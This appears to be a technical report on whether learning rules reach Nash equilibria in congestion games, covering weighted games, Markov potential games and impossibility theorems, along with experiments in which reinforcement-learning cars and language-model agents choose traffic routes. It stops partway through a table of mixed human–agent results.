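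The potential fails because it adds up costs as players arrive one at a time, and with unequal weights the total can depend on the order. This can happen even when each player's cost is multiplied by its weight, which does not change its incentives. On road 1, the weighted total is $\tfrac98(1\cdot1+2\cdot9)=21.375$ if the car arrives first, but $\tfrac98(2\cdot4+1\cdot9)=19.125$ if the truck does. With this weighting, an affine cost $ax+b$ always gives the same total in either order, so the construction works. Road 1 is the only road in this game whose cost is not affine.

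Exponential costs of the form $ae^{\phi x}+b$ also work if $\phi$ is the same on every resource. A player with weight $w$ then has its cost multiplied by $1-e^{-\phi w}$ instead. When that player arrives at a resource with load $x$, the exponential part of the sum grows by $a(e^{\phi(x+w)}-e^{\phi x})$. These increments add up to the same total in whatever order the players arrive. If $\phi$ differed between resources, a player would need different multipliers on different resources, which could change its incentives.

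*On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Harks and Klimm, 2012) proves that, for three or more players, a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every weighted game only if all its functions are affine or all are exponential with the same $\phi$. With two players, it is enough that the functions are monotonic and that the non-constant ones can be obtained from one another by rescaling and adding a constant. Standard models of real networks do not meet the three-player condition, including the fourth-power formula that US road planners use and the delay formula $1/(u-x)$ for a communication link of capacity $u$. For either formula, Harks and Klimm show that some three-player game has no pure equilibrium, even if every resource has the same cost function.

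The shape of the network can also guarantee a pure equilibrium. If each player picks one of several parallel roads and a road's cost never falls as its load grows, improving moves always end at a pure equilibrium, whatever the weights. A player who switches roads to lower their own cost can raise costs only for the players already on the new road. Those players end up with the same cost as the mover, which is less than the mover had before. Each move therefore makes the list of all players' costs, sorted from highest to lowest, smaller in dictionary order, so no joint choice can recur.

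In the car and truck game, learning does not settle. Suppose that each considers only its two good routes, and let $p$ be the probability that the car takes the zigzag and $q$ the probability that the truck goes north. The only Nash equilibrium is $p=0.8$, $q=0.125$. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of $p$ change at rate $q-\tfrac18$ and those of $q$ at rate $\tfrac12-\tfrac58p$, so the quantity

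$$p^4(1-p)\,q\,(1-q)^7$$

never changes. It is largest at the equilibrium, so play that starts elsewhere circles the equilibrium without getting closer. With the exponential rule and a constant step, the quantity falls in every round and play spirals outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it.

The players can still come very close to a pure equilibrium. When the car takes the zigzag and the truck goes north, the truck could save only 0.125 out of 42.125 by switching, so players who ignore gains that small would keep these routes. *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2020) reports that if costs are polynomials of degree $d$, there is always a joint choice from which no player can cut its cost by more than a factor of $d$. However, in some two-player games no joint choice brings this factor below about 1.153. Deciding whether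 a weighted game on a large network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players.

### Personal costs and a cycle around two equilibria

In a game with player-specific costs, players have equal weight, but each has its own cost function for every resource. Milchtaich proved in 1996 that such games always have a pure equilibrium on parallel roads if costs never fall with load, but that improving moves can cycle. The following game with three drivers has such a cycle. Each driver can use two of the three roads: a favourite that costs 1 when used alone and 4 when shared, and a fallback that costs 2 when used alone and 3 when shared.

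| | Favourite | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | C | B |
| Driver 2 | A | C |
| Driver 3 | B | A |

There are two pure equilibria. All three drivers can be on their favourites at a cost of 1 each, or all on their fallbacks at a cost of 2 each. Now start with driver 1 on B and the others on A, and let the drivers move one at a time:

1. Driver 1 moves to C and cuts its cost from 2 to 1.
2. Driver 2 joins driver 1 on C, which cuts driver 2's cost from 4 to 3.
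3. Driver 3 moves to B and cuts its cost from 2 to 1.
4. Driver 1 joins driver 3 on B, which cuts driver 1's cost from 4 to 3.
5. Driver 2 moves to A and cuts its cost from 2 to 1.
6. Driver 3 joins driver 2 on A, which cuts driver 3's cost from 4 to 3, and the drivers are back where they started.

Each move is the mover's best response. A potential would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value, so none can exist. But at each of the cycle's six joint choices, two drivers could gain by moving, and the cycle continues only if a particular one of them does. A move by the other would lead to an equilibrium. In step 2, for example, driver 3 could have moved from A to the empty road B, which would have put everyone on their favourite road. If one of the two drivers is picked at random to move each time, the drivers reach an equilibrium after two moves on average.

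More generally, Milchtaich gives a procedure for parallel roads that finds a short sequence of best responses from any joint choice to a pure equilibrium. On other networks, a pure equilibrium may not exist. The car and truck game becomes an example if both vehicles have weight 1 but different cost functions. When alone on a road, the car has the old cost at load 1 and the truck has the old cost at load 2. When they share a road, both have the old cost at load 3, so every entry in the table of costs stays the same.

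Milchtaich also states that every finite game has exactly the same payoffs as some weighted congestion game on a network, and as some congestion game with player-specific costs. A learning rule that worked in all games of either type would therefore work in every finite game. By contrast, congestion games with equal weights and common costs represent only the exact potential games.

### Trial and error in weakly acyclic games

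The three-driver game is weakly acyclic, which means from every joint choice, some sequence of improving moves by single players leads to a pure equilibrium. Every potential game has this property, but in other weakly acyclic games some sequences of improving moves cycle, so a learning rule needs enough randomness to leave the cycle.

Marden, Young, Arslan and Shamma published rules of this kind in 2009 for players who see only their own payoffs. In a simple version, each player remembers a usual choice and the cost it last had there. In each round it makes its usual choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise tries one at random. If the trial costs less than the remembered cost, it becomes the new usual choice, and if not, the player goes back to the old one. A player who makes its usual choice updates the remembered cost. For any $p < 1$, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the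 players are at a pure equilibrium with probability at least $p$ in every sufficiently late round.

In the three-driver game, a single successful trial by the right driver ends the cycle, so the cycling lasts on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. At an equilibrium, a lone trial raises the driver's own cost, so the driver goes back. The trial can also briefly raise another driver's remembered cost, which may make a bad road look attractive if that driver experiments in the next round. The drivers therefore need at least two trials close together to leave an equilibrium, and waiting for these takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or more. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the drivers spend almost all their time at an equilibrium.

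This rule can be slow. If the only improving path is long, the players must find each step by chance, and the theorem gives no practical time limit. Noisy costs are another problem, because one lucky trial can make a bad choice look good. Wang and Pavel's *A Modified Q-Learning Algorithm for Potential Games* describes the 2009 rule for noisy payoffs, which alternates between exploration and exploitation phases. Its designer must set in advance the length of the exploration phase, the exploration rate and how large a difference counts as an improvement.

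### Costs that depend on players elsewhere

In a standard congestion game, players on other resources do not affect a player's cost. Electricity prices can work differently, because demand at one charging station may raise the price at all of them. Sohet, Hayel and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Pure Nash Equilibrium in Smart Charging Games*, study a model in which each user of an electric vehicle picks a station $a$ and pays

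$$c_a=\alpha_a\,\lambda(L),\qquad L=\sum_j\alpha_{r_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is user $j$'s station, $\alpha_a$ measures how heavily demand at station $a$ burdens the grid, and $\lambda$ is an increasing function. Moving to a station with a lower $\alpha$ reduces both factors in the user's cost, so $\lambda(L)$ falls whenever a single user makes an improving move. This makes $\lambda(L)$ an ordinal potential, meaning that it changes in the same direction as the mover's cost but not necessarily by the same amount. So improving moves still end at a pure equilibrium.

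The users learn by linear reward-inaction, a rule that makes a player more likely to repeat its last action, in proportion to the reward. Sohet and colleagues prove that play follows the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero, and they conclude that it converges to a pure equilibrium. Their proof shows that the expected potential falls, but this alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because play could stop at a point where some user never tries the cheapest station. A simpler argument works for this game. The station with the lowest $\alpha$ is cheapest for each user whatever the others do, so each user's probability of choosing it rises steadily, as long as every user starts with some chance of picking it.

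That also makes the game much easier than most congestion games, because the users have nothing to coordinate. In the simulation, 1,500 users chose among three stations with coefficients of 1.12, 1.07 and 1.18, and in equilibrium all of them charge at the second. They needed hundreds of rounds to learn this with a step size of 0.5. When only one user updated per round, learning took over a thousand times as many rounds, roughly as expected, since each user then updates once in 1,500 rounds. The theorem does not cover a step size as large as 0.5, which can leave a user who is unlucky at first stuck at a more expensive station.

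### When play changes the game

Traffic can leave queues or damage that affect the next round. A Markov game represents these effects with a set of states. The current state determines the costs and, together with the players' choices, the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy gives a probability for each choice in each state. Its value $V^i_s$ is the expected total cost from state $s$ onwards, with costs $t$ rounds ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma<1$.

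Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the potential to this setting. They use payoffs, where this report uses costs. A Markov potential game has, for each starting state $s$, a function $\Phi_s$ of all the players' policies. Whenever player $i$ alone changes its policy, $\Phi_s$ changes by exactly the same amount as $V^i_s$.

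Such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Having a congestion game in every state does not guarantee this, as a counterexample from Leonardos and colleagues shows. In state 0, player 1 has a cost of 0 and player 2 has a cost of 2, whatever they choose. In state 1 the costs are reversed. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when their picks differ. Because the costs within each state are constant, each state is trivially a potential game. But player 1 wants to be in state 0 and player 2 wants to be in state 1, so in either state one player wants the picks to match and the other wants them to differ, and whatever definite picks they make, one of them gains by changing.

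The cause is a term that is harmless when the game never changes. In an ordinary congestion game, player $i$'s cost equals the potential with everyone present minus the potential of the game without player $i$:

$$c_i(s)=\Phi(s)-\Phi_{-i}(s_{-i})$$

Player $i$ cannot affect the subtracted term, so the term does not influence the player's choice. But if player $i$'s choices affect the next state, they also affect how long the game stays in each state, and therefore how often each subtracted term counts. The players' incentives then no longer come from a common function, so a congestion game in which heavy traffic damages the road may not be a Markov potential game. A congestion game whose costs vary with the weather is one, because the players do not influence the state.

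In Markov potential games, independent learners can use policy gradient. Each player uses the gradient of its own long-run cost, which measures how small changes in its policy would affect that cost, to adjust its policy in the direction that lowers the cost. Each player's gradient is also the potential's gradient with respect to that player's policy, so the separate updates together perform gradient descent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, at least one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. If the players estimate the gradients from play, the number of rounds is of order $1/\varepsilon^6$. Both are best-iterate guarantees, and the equilibrium that the players approach may be mixed. Leonardos and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient leads to deterministic policies from most starting points, as multiplicative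 weights does in most ordinary congestion games.

The bound for exact slopes also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, which is ten billion at $\gamma=0.99$. With eight players, four choices, two states, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the remaining constants set to 1, the bound is about $10^{15}$ rounds. Leonardos and colleagues tested a game of that size in which each player's cost falls as more players choose the same place. If more than four of the eight gather in one place, everyone's cost goes up and stays up until they spread out with two in each of the four places. In all the runs, the players learned to split four and four between the two best places, and to spread out evenly whenever costs were high. The step size was $10^{-4}$, thousands of times larger than the theorem allows. At $10^{-3}$, play no longer converged reliably.

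Two later papers strengthen the guarantee. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves last-iterate convergence for a related rule with a small constant step, but gives no rate. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) gives a rule for players who see only their own noisy costs. If everyone uses it, each player's regret and the sum of the gaps over all rounds grow slowly.

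In games without a potential function, adding states makes even a coarse correlated equilibrium hard to reach, although any no-regret rule finds one in an ordinary repeated game. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an accurate approximation of such an equilibrium when players learn from their own feedback, without communication or shared randomness. The proof assumes that a standard class of equilibrium problems takes nearly exponential time to solve. Part of the difficulty is that a different policy would have led a player through different states, so the player's past costs do not directly show what that policy would have cost.

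Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a rule that does converge, with an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ repetitions of a game that lasts $H$ rounds. With constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 22 repetitions for $H=1$ but more than 20 billion for $H=10$. With discounting, distant future costs hardly matter, so the players can ignore everything beyond a moderate horizon. The time needed then grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

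### Limits on all learning rules

Two theorems limit what learning rules can achieve in games in general. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell consider uncoupled rules, in which a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the rules discussed so far are uncoupled. The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and depend only on current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that the equilibrium attracts nearby play at an exponential rate.

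Their example has three players, but the car and truck are enough to show the main idea. At the equilibrium, the truck goes north with probability $q=\tfrac18$, which makes the car indifferent between its routes. The car's own equilibrium probability, $p=0.8$, depends only on the truck's costs. Suppose those costs change slightly, so that the equilibrium moves to $p=0.81$ with the same $q$. The car's rule does not depend on the truck's costs, so to rest at the equilibrium of both games, it must leave $p$ unchanged at 0.8 and also at 0.81. The same holds for every nearby value, so when $q=\tfrac18$, the rule never corrects an error in $p$. By the same reasoning, the truck's rule never corrects an error in $q$ when $p=0.8$. Near the equilibrium, the motion therefore has the form

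$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}p-0.8\\q-0.125\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0&a\\b&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p-0.8\\q-0.125\end{pmatrix}$$

for some numbers $a$ and $b$. The eigenvalues of this matrix sum to zero, but exponential attraction would need both to have negative real parts.

The theorem does not apply to rules that use memory or randomness. The trial-and-error rule uses both and finds pure equilibria in weakly acyclic games, even though its players know nothing about one another's costs. The theorem also does not apply to potential games, because they always have a pure equilibrium, so a mixed equilibrium like that of the car and truck can never be their only one. The players' costs also cannot vary independently, since each player's cost differs from the potential only by a term outside that player's control. A player who lowers its own cost therefore lowers the shared potential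 without knowing anyone else's costs.

*An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023), by Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, shows that for some games, no rule in which the current mixed strategies continuously determine the next ones leads to Nash equilibria from every starting point. This holds in both discrete and continuous time, even if the players know everything about the game. The paper uses a strict definition of convergence, in which the equilibria must be exactly the points to which play can keep returning under arbitrarily small disturbances.

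The proof uses a game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all mixed strategies has no holes. If every starting point led to the loop in this strict sense, the loop would have to share certain topological properties with the whole space, which it does not. Such games are exceptional, because a small change in the payoffs can break the loop. But Milionis and colleagues prove a similar result about approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive volume, provided the permitted error is small enough.

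This theorem does not apply to potential games either. Under continuous-time gradient descent, with strategies constrained to be probability distributions, the expected potential falls everywhere except at Nash equilibria. Play therefore approaches the set of equilibria from every starting point, though it may take a long time or end at a saddle point. Weighted games and games with player-specific costs have no such guarantee as a class. By Milchtaich's representation theorem, they include a copy of every finite game, and therefore of every game used in these two theorems.

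## Neural-network agents in traffic experiments

The learning rules described so far store a few numbers for each road or route, and a formula sets the delays. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns what a player observes into a choice, and training adjusts the network's weights. Several recent experiments use these networks to choose routes for autonomous cars, and a traffic simulator computes the delays. None of the convergence theorems above covers neural networks combined with a simulator, so the evidence comes from experiments. Other experiments use language models to choose the routes. Their weights stay fixed during the game, so they adapt only through the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

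### Ten autonomous cars on two roads

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, simulated 22 drivers who make the same trip every day and choose between two routes. Route 0 is shorter but has to give way where the routes meet, and route 1 is longer but has priority. SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle individually, computes the travel times. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everyone uses route 0 and 65.9 seconds if everyone uses route 1, and both of these outcomes are pure Nash equilibria.

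After 200 days of human learning, autonomous cars replaced ten of the drivers and trained for 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. Each car's inputs were its departure time and the number of earlier vehicles that had chosen each route, and its objective was to minimise its own travel time. The other 12 drivers kept to their routes.

When only one car was autonomous, every algorithm quickly found the better route. With ten cars learning at once, the results depended on the algorithm. In IQL, each car's network estimates the value of each route, as in tabular Q-learning. VDN and QMIX combine these estimates into one for the whole group. IPPO adjusts each car's choice probabilities directly and limits how far one update can move them, and MAPPO adds a shared estimate of future rewards during training. ISAC and MASAC also adjust probabilities but reward some randomness.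 The table gives the average travel time in seconds for all 22 vehicles after training, over repeated runs.

| Algorithm | Humans start on route 0 (53.1) | Humans start on route 1 (65.9) | Start on route 0, humans adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 | 72.3 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | 67.0 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| VDN | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| IQL | 68.3 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| MASAC | 69.7 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
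| ISAC | 71.8 | 70.6 | 68.1 |

When the human drivers did not adapt, only IPPO and MAPPO came close to equilibrium. They needed about 1,000 days when the humans were on route 1 and about 6,000 when they were on route 0. Even then, some IPPO cars were still on the wrong route in some runs. IPPO's average time was 57.4 seconds, but a full return to route 0 would give exactly 53.1, because the simulator gives identical times for identical choices. Over the whole period, the average human driver lost about 12 or 13 hours with these two algorithms and 33 to 36 hours with the others. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as four autonomous cars.

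The five algorithms that failed all learn from stored records of past trips, while IPPO and MAPPO do not. An old record shows how long a route took when the other cars behaved differently, much like the outdated estimates that cause the cycles in tabular Q-learning. Psarou and colleagues attribute the failure of ISAC and MASAC to learning from old data combined with neural networks, but suspect that QMIX and VDN failed because they were designed for cooperative tasks. The algorithms differ in too many ways for this experiment to show why the five failed.

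Centralised control did not reliably help either. With humans on route 0, centralised versions of IPPO and MAPPO both ended with an average trip time of 75.2 seconds.

### Three real road networks

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, built a benchmark from 29 real road networks and tested four of these algorithms on three of the networks. Each driver chose among four routes. Human drivers learned for 200 days. Autonomous cars then replaced 40% of them and trained for 6,000 days, while the remaining humans stopped learning. IQL and IPPO cars were trained to minimise their own travel time, and MAPPO and QMIX cars to minimise the group's. The table gives the average travel time across all vehicles, in minutes, from the best of three runs.

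| How the autonomous cars choose | St. Arnoult, 222 drivers | Provins, 523 drivers | Ingolstadt, 1,035 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the humans did | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.15 | 2.81 | 4.29 |
| QMIX | 3.20 | 2.96 | 4.36 |
| IPPO | 3.28 | 2.88 | 4.40 |
| MAPPO | 3.32 | 2.92 | 4.44 |
| IQL | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.45 |
| Uniformly at random | 3.38 | 2.93 | 4.45 |

No algorithm did as well as the human drivers, or even as well as always taking the route that would be fastest with no traffic. In Ingolstadt, IQL and MAPPO were practically no better than random choice after 6,000 days. Training QMIX for 20,000 days did not help much.

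Akman and colleagues credit QMIX with beating the humans in St. Arnoult in two of three runs, because the autonomous cars averaged 3.12 minutes and the earlier average was 3.15. But the earlier average covers all drivers, not just the 40% whom the cars replaced, so the two averages are for different sets of trips. The average for all drivers and autonomous cars together still rose.

The empty-road rule performed strongly, which suggests that congestion only modestly affects the best route for most of these drivers. If so, the road networks are a fairly easy test, since a car could do well by ignoring the other cars. The algorithms still had to learn this from travel times that kept changing as hundreds of other cars learned too.

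### Charging cars for the delays they cause

A car that minimises only its own travel time ignores the delay it causes others. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, add that delay to the reward. They rerun each day's traffic without the car and compare everyone else's travel times. If $e_i$ is car $i$'s own time and $m_i$ is the total time its presence adds to the other trips, the car minimises

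$$e_i+\beta m_i$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight on other people's delays. Economists call $m_i$ the car's marginal cost to others.

For example, suppose ten drivers choose between road A, which always takes 10 minutes, and road B, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Six choose B. If one of them stayed at home, the other five would each take 5 minutes instead of 6, so the marginal cost of that driver is 5 minutes. With $\beta=1$, the driver's cost on B is $6+5=11$, so A is better at 10.

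This changes the game as well as the learning. With selfish drivers, nine or ten use B in equilibrium, and the trips take 91 or 100 minutes in total. With $\beta=1$, exactly five use B and the total is 75 minutes, the lowest possible. With a larger weight, $\beta=3$, too few drivers use B (only three), and the total rises to 79 minutes.

When $\beta=1$, total travel time is an exact potential even if the original game has none, as long as the same choices always produce the same delays. Each car's cost is then everyone's total travel time minus the total without that car. The car's choice of route cannot affect the second total, so when one car switches, its cost changes by exactly as much as the total travel time, however complicated the simulator is.

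In the two-route network, Psarou and colleagues used a variant of the reward that converts each other driver's delay to a number between −1 and 1 before adding them up, with $\beta=200$. If times enter in seconds, delaying one other driver by one second counts as much as 152 seconds of an autonomous car's own travel time. Ten autonomous cars again joined 12 humans on route 0. With selfish rewards, the cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds after training and the humans 64 to 70, depending on the algorithm. With the new reward, the cars averaged 57 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. Two of the algorithms, MAPPO and UCB (a rule that favours routes it has tried less often), came close to the best joint choice within about 100 days. IDQN, another name for IQL with neural networks, took about 400.

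Psarou and colleagues argue that the new reward speeds up learning without changing the equilibrium. They checked all 1,024 joint choices of the ten cars and found that, for every positive weight they tested up to 100, the only equilibrium had every car on route 0. Their general argument assumes that when a car switches routes to shorten its own trip, the total travel time of the other cars never increases. This assumption holds in this network, where the selfish equilibrium is the best outcome, but not in the example with roads A and B.

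They also tried a network where the two differ, a version of St. Arnoult with 111 drivers, ten of them autonomous, and 300 days of training. Total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, a drop much smaller than the variation between selfish runs. The ten cars together saved about 7 seconds, almost all of it on one car's trip.

A year later, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) reported a larger test in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They trained autonomous cars for 10,000 days in Ingolstadt and Provins with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes choices more likely when they lead to good rewards. The table gives the time saved in Ingolstadt when 40% of vehicles were autonomous, compared with the period before autonomous cars were introduced. Negative numbers mean longer trips.

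| Which cars count others' delays, with β = 0.1 | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| The 10% with the largest effect on traffic | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| The 40% with the largest effect on traffic | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |

The reward reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third. Psarou and colleagues also report that the autonomous cars gained, but the difference of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs.

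Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 helped the humans by only another 0.1 points, while the autonomous cars did 1.3 points worse and the average for everyone also got worse. Noise is a more likely cause than overshooting. Removing one car can slightly change hundreds of other trips, and a larger weight makes those changes a larger part of what the car learns from. A weight of 0.2 should not overshoot as $\beta=3$ does in the example, since $\beta=1$ makes total travel time the potential.

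The reward also leaves owners with a reason to opt out. When only the 10% of cars with the largest effect counted others' delays, those cars lost 0.18% while the selfish ones gained 4.21%. When the 10% were chosen at random, they gained 3.45% and the selfish cars gained 3.78%, so part of the earlier gap may reflect which trips the most influential cars make. Computing the delays for every car took over 4 million extra simulations. Restricting the computation to 40% of the cars saved about 40% of those runs, after counting the runs needed to find which cars have the largest effect.

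These selfish cars clearly beat the humans they replaced, whereas no algorithm in URB matched human drivers on the same Ingolstadt network with the same share of autonomous cars. The choice of algorithm is only one possible reason for the difference. The cars in the 2026 experiment also trained for longer and received an estimate of the current travel time on each route. The human drivers in that experiment chose partly at random, which left room for improvement, while URB's always took the route they expected to be fastest.

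### Algorithm, simulator or human drivers?

Learning could fail here because of the algorithm, because human drivers adapt at the same time, or because the simulator's delays do not form a congestion game.

The first experiment on two routes gives the clearest evidence about the effect of the algorithm. It tested seven algorithms on the same network with the same human drivers. Two reached or nearly reached equilibrium, so an equilibrium existed and cars could learn it. Every algorithm succeeded when only one car was learning, so the difficulty comes from several cars learning at the same time.

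Adapting humans can ruin an otherwise good result. In the last column of the first table, each human may move to the other route with a probability of 10%. The averages for IPPO and MAPPO rise above 70 seconds, which is worse than if everyone used route 1. But the other five algorithms failed even when the humans stayed put, and so did the algorithms in URB. Akman and colleagues also replaced every driver in St. Arnoult with an autonomous car, and still no algorithm beat the empty-road rule. Human adaptation is therefore not necessary for failure. (Random switching is also a crude model of how people respond to traffic.)

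The simulator does depart from a congestion game. Suppose the delay on each route depended only on its own number of users and never fell as that number rose. Write $c_0(k)$ and $c_1(k)$ for the delays with $k$ users. If everyone on route 0 is an equilibrium, then $c_0(22)\le c_1(1)$. If everyone on route 1 is an equilibrium too, then $c_1(22)\le c_0(1)$. Together these give

$$c_0(1)\le c_0(22)\le c_1(1)\le c_1(22)\le c_0(1)$$

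so all four delays would have to be equal. In the simulator, the two equilibria take 53.1 and 65.9 seconds. The reason is the junction, where cars on route 0 have to wait for cars on route 1. In one joint choice that Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues examined, removing a car from route 1 shortened the trip of a car on route 0 by 21 seconds. Removing another car on route 1 shortened it by 9.6 seconds, although that car set off later.

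The junction makes the game partly one of coordination, since every driver who moves to route 1 makes route 0 slower for the rest. This may explain why exploration by ten cars is so disruptive and why adapting humans can lead everyone away from the better equilibrium, but no experiment here isolates the effect. A direct test would run the same algorithms on the same network but calculate each road's delay only from the number of cars on it. Random variation in traffic seems to matter less, since Psarou and colleagues got similar results when they varied the simulator's random seed.

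Nobody knows whether the simulated game has a pure equilibrium in the larger towns. Checking every combination of route choices is possible for ten cars with two routes each, but not for 414 cars with four routes each.

### Language models and the form of their history

A language model playing a repeated game needs a written record of earlier rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested eight ways of writing this record with 18 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experiment copied a 2009 laboratory study by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues in which 18 people chose routes for 40 rounds.

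In the first game, 18 agents choose between two routes, each with a cost of 210 plus ten times its number of users. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route, and each agent's cost is 300. The second game adds a zero-cost bridge between the routes, as in the Braess network. Taking the bridge replaces a fixed cost of 210 with one that rises with traffic but never exceeds 180, so it always lowers an agent's cost by at least 30. In equilibrium, all 18 agents take the bridge, and each agent's cost is 360.

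The prompt contained either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including the agent's own replies, or a short summary. It reported either the agent's payoffs or its regret in each round, meaning how much better the best route would have been, and it included either the agent's own choices or everyone's. The table shows how many of the 18 agents used the bridge on average.

| Information in the prompt | Full transcript | Summary |
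|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The people in the original experiment averaged 14.8, and simulated players using multiplicative weights averaged 13.9. The same model can therefore play much closer to equilibrium than people do, or much further from it, depending only on how its history is written. The comparison with multiplicative weights is weak because it used only one learning rate and only 40 rounds.

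A prompt that reports regret gives an agent some of the information that a learner with only payoffs must get by exploring. The reported regret is always zero for an agent that uses the bridge and positive for one that does not. Learning to use the bridge leaves the agents worse off here, since each agent's payoff is 60 lower at equilibrium than under an even split without the bridge.

In the game with two routes, each route had about nine users on average under nearly every prompt. But in a typical round, only about 15% of the agents with full transcripts were on the less crowded route, compared with about 40% of those with summaries. Most of the agents with full transcripts were switching routes at the same time, like the two drivers who keep switching together. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' explanations and noticed that those with full transcripts often reacted only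 to the latest round.

### A warning that keeps a road empty

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied how crowds of AI agents respond to public messages. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road used by a share $x$ of the agents takes $20+80x$ minutes, so every trip takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days, plus a message shown to all agents. The prompt also told each agent to consider how others might react.

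| Daily message | Average trip, minutes | Share taking the road that was less crowded the day before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 | 69% |
| The name of the less crowded road | 64 | 54% |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 | 4% |

Nearly all the agents switched roads every day when they received no message, but nearly all stayed on one crowded road when they received the warning. When 47 agents share a road, each trip takes 95.2 minutes, and any one agent could cut its trip to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. Almost none switched, even when Ezaki and colleagues continued the runs to round 100, so the agents had settled into a pattern that was not an equilibrium.

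The two failures cost about the same for a simple reason. Let $f$ be the share of agents who take the road that was less crowded the day before. The average trip is then

$$60+160\bigl[(\bar f-\tfrac12)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f)\bigr]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over rounds. Following the emptier road 96% of the time and avoiding it 96% of the time are equally far from one half. Fifty agents who each tossed a coin would average 60.8 minutes.

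The formula also explains why warning only some of the agents helped. About 70% of agents who see travel times choose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who see the warning. Warning roughly 30% of the agents should therefore bring the average share on that road close to one half. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned.

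Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip only from 95 to 86 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier the next day, so the congestion moved there. The average trip later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

The warning's effect depends on the model. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's average fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75 when it was allowed to reason before answering. But reasoning does not always prevent crowding. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road in all ten of its runs at its default reasoning level, even when the message contained no warning.

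### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw travel times and 61.8 when they saw the warning, almost exactly what coin tosses would give. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

Some of the people usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable across the two halves of the session. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the emptier road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people. Differences between players can therefore balance the roads, as randomising does in a mixed equilibrium, although the experiment does not prove that they did so here.

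Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, in 24 groups of 20. All saw the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip, minutes | Agents' average trip, minutes | Everyone's average trip, minutes | How often people took the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
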